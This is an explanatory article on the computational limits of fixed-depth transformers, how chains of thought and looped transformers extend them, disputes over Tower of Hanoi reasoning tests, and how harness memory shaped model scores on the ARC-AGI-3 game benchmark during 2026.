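Even a transformer that represents its problem well may fail if the calculation needs more sequential steps than its layers can carry out. Each layer can use only what the layer below has computed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but with L layers, information still passes through at most L stages before the next token appears.

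### Tracking five objects

Some long tasks don't need many steps in a row. To work out whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch, a network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, and attention is well suited to counting. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example where counting isn't enough. Five balls lie in a row, and the text lists pairs of positions whose balls change places. If the row starts as ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. The same swaps in a different order can give a different result. For four balls or fewer, mathematicians know shortcuts that need only a fixed number of stages however long the list is, but they know of none for five.

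To make the limit precise, researchers treat one pass of a transformer as a circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. One pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰, as long as it stores its numbers to a precision of about log n bits. A larger class, NC¹, lets the depth of the circuit grow in proportion to log n. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that every other state-tracking task in that class can be converted into it. The result is therefore conditional:

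If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of swaps in one pass.

Most complexity theorists believe the condition holds, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still described it as a conjecture in November.

A depth of log n is enough because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and only twenty for a million. The limit implies that every fixed-depth network fails at some length, but because the required depth grows so slowly, that length could be far beyond anything a user would ask for.

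He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements small transformers can track in sequence. They used a variant of the five-ball problem limited to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. During training they gave the models the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. A two-layer model tracked about 8 rearrangements before failing, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. The two-layer model's limit stayed at about 8 however long the input was.

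### Writing down the intermediate results

A model that writes its working can get around the limit because it reads each token it has written before it computes the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe this as applying the same function f again and again to a growing text. If f^k(x) is the prompt x followed by k written tokens, then

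f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where the dot means "followed by". For the five balls, the model can write CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. Each new row depends only on the last one and the next swap, which a shallow network can handle, and the number of swaps no longer matters. How much a chain of thought adds depends on how quickly its length grows with the input.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
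|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no concrete problem known to benefit |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the five balls |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is practical. A fixed number of written steps isn't enough, since *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a single step leaves a transformer within TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer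 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the length of the chain.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for school mathematics, including the evaluation of expressions such as (3 + 4) × 2 − 5. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a length at which no such network can evaluate every expression correctly if it must answer at once. But a network with five layers and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length if it rewrites them one operation at a time, here as 7 × 2 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9. Feng and colleagues say that this increases the network's "effective depth", because each written line carries results from the top layer back to the bottom one. They also show that a recurrent network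 of fixed size can't solve the expressions by writing out the same steps, so attention is an advantage here because it can look back at the whole previous line.

Their experiments agree with the theory. On four tasks, two of them mathematical, transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on worked solutions learned all four and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

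He and colleagues tested whether the content of the written steps matters or the model just benefits from more time. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 answers. Filler gives the network more tokens to process in parallel, but they don't carry results back to the first layer.

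They also trained models to write only every second result, every fourth, and so on, and all of these models did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this, because a four-layer model that can track 30 rearrangements without writing anything should be able to combine two between written steps. The models more likely failed because of how they learn. As in the path-star puzzle, when a model has to learn several steps at once, training doesn't reward it for getting the first one right.

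He and colleagues gave larger, open-weight Qwen3 models the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, with a table of what each rotation does. With its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3%. The depth limit probably didn't cause these failures, because the models did just as badly without a chain of thought on two sets of rearrangements for which shallow shortcuts exist, and a network with dozens of layers should easily be able to track four rotations.

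Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students. On MATH-500, an easier set, four models lost 52 to 60 points and still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. So these models depend heavily on their written working. The results don't rule out solving the same problems in a single pass, because nobody knows how many consecutive steps a typical competition problem requires.

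### Longer problems and the Tower of Hanoi

A chain of thought makes it possible to solve problems of any length, but a model may not learn a method that works on problems longer than those it was trained on. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites earlier work in which trained models learned shortcuts that failed on longer problems. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, review attempts to avoid this. Transformers cope best with longer problems when the method can be described briefly using operations that attention does easily, such as counting, but even then they may fail. In another approach, researchers trained models to imitate a Turing machine in very small steps, with the inputs to each step copied out beside it. This helped on a variety of tasks, but the trained Qwen2.5 models still did worse than stronger commercial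 models such as o4-mini.

The best-known dispute about longer problems concerns the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In the simple and widely published solution, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg by the same method, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it.

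In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero from about eight disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy fell to nearly zero, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

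Lawsen (2025) raised the main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One is that the full answer can exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the answer for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, and the models had only 64,000. Models also sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the list too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

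The output limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models stopped well short of the limit. The programs show that the models knew the method, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the program appears in many textbooks and a computer carries out the moves.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the collapse came at about the same point. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a long procedure accurately, and would have failed even with a perfect plan. A small error rate is enough to produce what looks like a collapse. If a model had an independent 0.997 probability of getting each move right, it would finish seven disks 68% of the time, eight disks 46% and ten disks 5%. Real errors were less regular. Claude 3.7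 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks.

The depth limit doesn't explain the failures either. If each move is written as a disk and the peg it goes to, a model can locate a disk by looking up the last move that mentioned it, which takes very few layers. Tracking the five balls is harder because "swap positions 1 and 3" doesn't identify the balls in those positions. Merrill and colleagues similarly point out that following a chess game is as hard as tracking five objects if the moves are written only as starting and finishing squares, but may be easier in the usual notation, which also includes the piece.

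Lawsen's other objection is right, because Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their guard have to cross a river in a small boat, and no one may be with another pair's guard unless their own guard is there. The study used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more, but a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across. This doesn't excuse every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of this puzzle.

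Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position of the disks with each request. The model no longer had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards and spent long stretches moving disks back and forth. The model did much better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, where the length of a solution was evidently a poor measure of how hard it is to find. It reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

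All of these tests used models from the first half of 2025, and with so few trials (10 per puzzle in the replication, 25 in the original) they show only roughly where the models failed. They are good evidence that reasoning models of that period made too many errors in long procedures, but weak evidence of a permanent limit of transformers, especially since much smaller networks do well when the procedure comes in the right form.

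### A stack for long plans

For the Tower of Hanoi, Futuhi and Sturtevant keep a stack of instructions outside the network and show the model only the top one at each step. If that instruction is "move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3", the model replaces it with three others: move two disks from peg 1 to peg 2, move disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 3, and move two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. The software then shows the model the first of these, which it breaks down in the same way. When an instruction involves only one disk, the model outputs the move. The model doesn't have to remember the rest of the plan because the stack stores it.

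With this arrangement, a transformer with roughly 12 million weights, trained from scratch, solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks. The 20-disk solution has more than a million moves. In an earlier version, the model also had to calculate the address of the next instruction. That version solved 92% of puzzles with up to 15 disks when the researchers withheld 5% of the possible instructions from training, and 41% when they withheld half. Most failures came from wrong addresses, and these errors disappeared when a separate program did the arithmetic.

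The method also worked for rearranging stacks of blocks and for sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part of it. After training on 500 examples of each size from 5 to 40, the model solved all the test problems in both tasks. It also learned to search mazes systematically, and failed once in 150 searches of the largest mazes. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model nearly 800 times its size, completed none of the searches when the researchers put it in the same software and described the task in a prompt.

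Futuhi and Sturtevant give a mathematical reason for showing the model so little. As in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, the chance that a long plan goes off track depends on the balance between errors and recovery. The model's error rate per step stays constant if it is given only what it needs. If it is given everything it has written so far, the error rate rises with each step and approaches 1 − 1/V, which is the error rate of guessing at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. This result holds only if there is a limit to how sharply attention can pick out the relevant tokens. The theorem describes what happens as the text grows without end, so it doesn't show how much harm a few thousand extra tokens would do.

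The results are weaker as evidence of transfer. The training data for the 20-disk puzzle came from puzzles with up to 20 disks, so the test used new instructions but not longer problems. Planning failed when the researchers gave a block a number that the model hadn't seen in training, a change that wouldn't trouble a person who can already stack numbered blocks. It also failed on larger block and pancake problems, because the model had never learned what the extra labels meant, and on maps with open spaces instead of corridors.

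A model pretrained on ordinary text would at least have learned that 41 is a number like 40, so the difficulty with the unseen label may be specific to small models trained from scratch. But while an external stack allowed a small network to follow a procedure for a million moves without error, this reliability did not help it solve problems outside its training distribution. Discussions of long tasks often treat these two abilities as one. The researchers had also worked out the procedure themselves and taught it to the model, so the model didn't have to find a plan.

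### Running the same layers again

The other way to get more steps is to change the network. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, as usual. A block of layers updates these lists, but instead of passing the result to new layers, the network feeds it back into the same block. If x is the encoded prompt and h_t the state after t loops, then

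h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)

where F is the block, with the same weights every time. After the last loop, the network reads the next token from the final state. A block of four layers that runs ten times is as deep as an ordinary network with 40 layers but has only a tenth as many weights. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes this as separating the depth of a computation from the number of parameters.

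A network with a fixed number of loops is still a circuit of fixed depth, so He and colleagues' limit still applies to it. Looping removes that limit only if harder inputs get more loops. In principle, the number of loops can grow quite slowly, because the network can combine neighbouring swaps at every position at once. Ten rounds of this are enough for 1,000 swaps.

Some designs look recurrent but have the same limit as a transformer. State-space models such as Mamba read a text from left to right and update a state with

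h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

where x_i is the current token. In Mamba, A_i is diagonal, which means that it can strengthen or weaken each number in the state but can't move a number from one place to another. The order of such changes makes no difference to their combined effect, whereas the order of swaps does. Merrill and colleagues proved that these models also fall within TC⁰, while a simple recurrent network with one layer learned to track the rearrangements. When they let the whole matrix A_i depend on the current token, a state-space model could learn it too.

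*SanSi* (2026) gives some of the clearest evidence that loops help on longer problems. In one of its tasks, each person in a chain says that the next tells the truth or lies, and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. The model was trained on chains of up to 8 statements and tested on chains of up to 16. It was at least 75% accurate at every length up to 3 with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four. On a task about swapping objects, this limit rose from 2 with one loop to 9 with eight. Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many weights, had the same training but answered in a single pass, and its limit was only 3 on both tasks. After training for four times as long, it was still at chance on lengths it hadn't been trained on.

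This comparison is stronger evidence about what the models learn than about what a single pass can compute. A network could solve the liar task in one pass by counting how many people are called liars and checking whether the number is even, as with the light switch. The single-pass model didn't learn this shortcut, while the looped model apparently learned a method that it could continue with more loops. That is still an advantage of looping, because solving unfamiliar problems requires methods that extend to new cases.

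Looping can give a model enough depth to solve a problem without the model learning an exact method for solving it. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports tests on tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. A transformer that ran one loop per rearrangement got 68.2% of sequences completely right at 40 rearrangements, which was within its training range, and none at 1,000. A version that ran one loop for every eight rearrangements got at most 14.4% right at 40 and none at 100 or more. At 1,000 rearrangements it ran 125 loops, although ten rounds of combining the rearrangements in pairs would have been enough.

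### The hierarchical and tiny recursive models

Two small looped networks attracted attention in 2025 for their scores on the ARC puzzles. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state several times, the slow module then updates once using the result, and the fast module starts again. The slow module is meant to handle the overall plan and the fast one the details. An outer loop repeats this whole process, starting each time from the network's previous state, to improve the answer.

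ARC Prize verified that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. A transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the model's two modules, so the hierarchy contributed little. Changing the number of passes through the outer loop had a much larger effect, so the model's performance came mainly from repeatedly refining its answer.

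The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps the refinement and drops the hierarchy. It has a single network with about 7 million weights. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *ARC Prize 2025*. The network holds three things: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a scratch state z. In each round it first updates the scratch state n times,

z ← f(x, y, z)

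and then uses the result to revise the answer,

y ← f(y, z)

The model does this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct an early mistake instead of building on it. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reports 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5, a vastly larger model and the best commercial one it had verified as of that December.

Recurrence doesn't explain all of these scores, because part of the performance comes from test-time training. Chollet and colleagues count both models among systems that start with no pretraining and do all their important task-specific training at test time, on the example grids of the puzzles they have to solve. Another system in this group, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights and trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by searching for a compact description of each puzzle. A network that has to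 be trained on each new set of puzzles isn't an example of a fixed reasoning skill that transfers.

### Loops compared with written steps

In theory, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve anything a looped transformer can. A looped network that runs for a polynomial number of loops does a polynomial amount of work, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time. So even if a problem needs many consecutive steps, that is no reason to think only a recurrent network can solve it.

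Loops may still need fewer steps. A model that writes down the order of the balls after every swap writes 1,000 rows for 1,000 swaps, while ten loops could be enough. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves a related result for a task in which each item in a text points to an earlier one and the model has to follow k pointers. A one-layer transformer needs at least k written steps unless it is very large, so a shallow network that writes only a few steps can't always replace a deeper one. The proof covers only one-layer networks, which have far fewer layers than large language models.

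So far, written steps have been easier to learn than steps inside a loop, because developers have plenty of worked solutions to train on and each written step gives the model a target. The steps inside a loop have no targets unless someone supplies them. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that a looped network could in principle do L steps of reasoning internally for each token it writes. But it warns that learning gets harder as L grows, because the training text then shows only every L-th result, and it suggests teaching the network some of the hidden results directly. Skipping results can be a serious problem for ordinary transformers, since He and colleagues' models failed as soon as they had to skip even one.

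None of the 2026 experiments fairly compares looping with a chain of thought. *SanSi* compares a looped model with one that answers in a single pass, so it doesn't show how either would do against a chain of thought. On rearranging five objects, small transformers that wrote out every result made no errors on sequences up to length 128, while the looped network in *The Lagrangian Brain* was right on about two-thirds of sequences of length 40. But these were separate studies that trained their models differently and used slightly different problems. A fair comparison would need to give both kinds of model the same data and computing power, and test them on problems several times longer than those in training.

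Repeated refinement can also happen outside the network. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54% when software from the company Poetiq had the model check and revise its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. A network that could do the same refinement internally might be much cheaper, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for recurrence.

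However, written steps are easier to check than reasoning done in loops. If each step follows from a few earlier ones, a second model can verify a long chain in a single pass, as He and colleagues show, because it can examine all the steps at the same time. A single-pass checker can't do this if the reasoning takes place in loops and only the conclusion appears. On a problem that needs many consecutive steps, it would then be no better at recognising a right answer than at finding one.

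## How language models went from under 1% to near 100% on unfamiliar games

The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can follow rules it has been given. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions, so the player first has to discover the rules. At launch, every leading language model scored below 1%. By September, one had reached 99.9%. Models had improved a great deal in those six months, but the software around them had also begun to preserve much more of their earlier work, and the two changes are easy to confuse.

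### What the games demand

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nothing happens between turns, so speed doesn't matter.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four demands: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left corner. A new player has to press keys to see what they do (exploration), work out how the bucket's direction affects the painting (modelling), guess that the pattern in the corner is the target (goal-setting) and find a sequence of turns and dips that reproduces it (planning).

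The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The player doesn't have to remember any of this after the game ends, so the skill is closer to working memory and in-context learning than to continual learning, which is what ARC Prize calls it.

The designers also tested for novelty by checking whether one program could solve two games. If it could, and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set. These games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind.

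ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. But the counts for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

### How the score works

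The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the median person who completed level l took h_l actions and the model took a_l, the model's score for the level is

S_l = (h_l / a_l)²

A model that beats the human baseline can earn slightly more than 1, up to a cap, and a level it doesn't finish earns 0. Reasoning between moves is free. Later levels count for more, so a game with n levels has the score

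E = (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose the median person took 10, 20 and 30 actions on the three levels of a game. A model that took 10, 25 and 60 would get level scores of 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and its score for the game would be (1 + 1.28 + 0.75)/6, or about 51%. If the model had failed the last level, it would have scored 38%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

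A score of 25% can therefore mean that a model won every level but took twice as many actions as a person. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and finishing at that limit would score only 4%. The formula makes progress look more sudden than it is, since a model that always finished at the limit could go from 4% to 100% by cutting its actions to a fifth. But the formula alone doesn't explain the low scores at launch. A model would get at least 4% for finishing a whole game, so an average of 0.5% means it finished at most one game in eight.

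In April, ARC Prize made the comparison with people a little easier. It changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median person and raised the most a level could earn from 100% to 115%. The old baseline could be set by a single lucky run, because on at least one level an early guess determined how few actions a player could need. The 100% cap also meant that a player who beat the baseline on every other level couldn't make up for one poor one. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores. Under the revised rule, the launch scores were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok-4.20.

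A much simpler system had done better in a 2025 preview competition, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it tried as many of those actions as possible. The language models were tested on different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that persistent trial and error worked better than the language models' approach.

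### Why the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, covers 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a method for copying the pattern, and scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

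The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. A model would form a complete theory of the game from a slight visual resemblance, then waste moves testing controls that didn't exist.

Winning a level could even make a model do worse on the next one. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game, where the first of seven levels is worth at most 3.6%.

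According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 quickly compressed what it saw into a confident theory that was often wrong, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing what it saw into a theory at all. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirroring but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

These diagnoses are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.5's official runs didn't include its reasoning, so the researchers used separate runs that prompted it to explain itself. It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to poor reasoning rather than poor memory. At that time the official harness discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move, and a model that has lost its reasons for an idea may well fail to pursue it. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for Opus's teleporting theory, because Opus held on to that theory.

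### Two harnesses and two sets of games

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this scandalously good compared with other models, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% about three months earlier and the best score in between was 1.5%. He also called it scandalously bad compared with people, who he said reliably score above 90%. That figure is too high, since OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

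GPT-5.6 could already solve 92.5% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A static puzzle presents all its evidence at once, whereas the games reveal it over hundreds of moves, and a player has to keep track of what it has already tried.

As OpenAI objected, the official harness made this harder. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, roughly triple its score on those games without them. The 7.8% came from the semi-private set, so comparing it with the 38.3% would overstate the gain as fivefold. The settings also cut the model's output to a sixth, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

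Some press coverage mixed up the two sets of games. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that month. Opus 5's score was from the harder semi-private games, so the two figures don't show which model was better.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

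Even the basic harness has changed slightly since March. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to pass information to its next turn, whereas the launch prompt mentioned only that the model's reply would carry over. Some of the later improvement may come from this hint.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six settings that control how much private reasoning the model does before each move.

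| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, though scores so close to the maximum would hide small differences. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, far above its 62.7% with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. The amount of reasoning mattered much more under the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it on each turn.

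Oddly, Astra did twice as well with the Standard harness when its effort was set to "none" as when it was set to "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Without private reasoning, the model may work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep.

Better memory also saved money. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. In the cases both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

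TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if they came from the same test. The correction is right, but the headline goes too far, because getting close to 100% took both a better model and better memory. With the Standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With settings much like the adapter's, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, even on easier games.

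Astra's notes, in which it invented a compact notation for each game, give some idea of what had improved. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the time, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. A plan might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. Other notes list the coordinates of each control. ARC Prize had found this kind of compression missing in May. Opus 5 had already shown signs of it in July, when it translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder.

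When Astra could also run code, it wrote a program that compared the predicted consequences of its actions with what happened in the game, and it used the results. Within a game, this counts against Richard Sutton's argument that language models don't really predict the consequences of their actions. Astra's results also count against the claim, suggested by Yann LeCun's view, that a language model can't discover how an unfamiliar world works. They are weaker evidence about the video and sensor readings LeCun has in mind, because the games are deterministic, have only a few controls and always have a definite goal.

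Astra also learned from less experience than people did. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than models, even after models learned to finish the games. The result matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. But the 99.9% run works out at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

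### Scores by December

ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter but 49.8% without it.

| Model | Date of official result (2026) | Standard harness or its predecessor | Provider Adapter |
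|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness. It is almost certainly the adapter score, since it is far above the Standard score.

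Only the strongest models are near 100%. In the same list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scores 10.1%, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 2.6%. Inkling solves 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, so skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% using a system that runs offline, so a large commercial model isn't essential. Some of the rise since March may reflect practice on similar games, because developers of later models knew the format.

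### What the gap between harnesses shows

Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so the difference in its scores comes from the harnesses. This is strong evidence that better memory helps a model with unfamiliar problems, and that a developer can provide better memory without changing the weights.

These games require some memory almost by definition, because a player who forgot everything after each move would have to keep rediscovering what the keys do. But the Standard harness already provides some memory, so the gap doesn't measure how a model would do without any. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can score well with notes it chooses to keep.

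The gap depends on the model as well as the memory. Without the adapter, Argon lost 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 and Fable 5.2 about 17. Fable may write better notes. A developer may also have trained its model to rely on preserved reasoning, in which case the Standard score would understate how much written notes could help a model trained to use them.

We also cannot tell from the gap which part of memory matters, because the adapter both preserves private reasoning and compacts old material. OpenAI also changed both in its July test and reported only the combined score. Astra gained 61.5 points from the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a fuller record of earlier moves and screens. Identifying the cause would require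 tests that change one component at a time, with the same model and games.

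## Which kinds of memory produced the gains

In October, *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) separated some of the changes that ARC Prize's two harnesses combine. It starts from the idea that shortening a model's history does serious harm only when it removes something the model can't observe again.

### Facts a model can look up again

Lencevicius first tested the idea on an invented task. In each episode the model works through a series of routine steps. It sees a fact at one step and, much later, must choose an action that depends on that fact. There are ten options, so a guess is right 10% of the time. In half the episodes the model can also look up the fact again, but this uses up a step. One harness kept the whole history, and another kept only the most recent turns, up to 24,000 tokens. Each figure below is a success rate over 200 episodes.

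| Model | Lookup available | Whole history | Recent turns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 100% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 100% | 0% |

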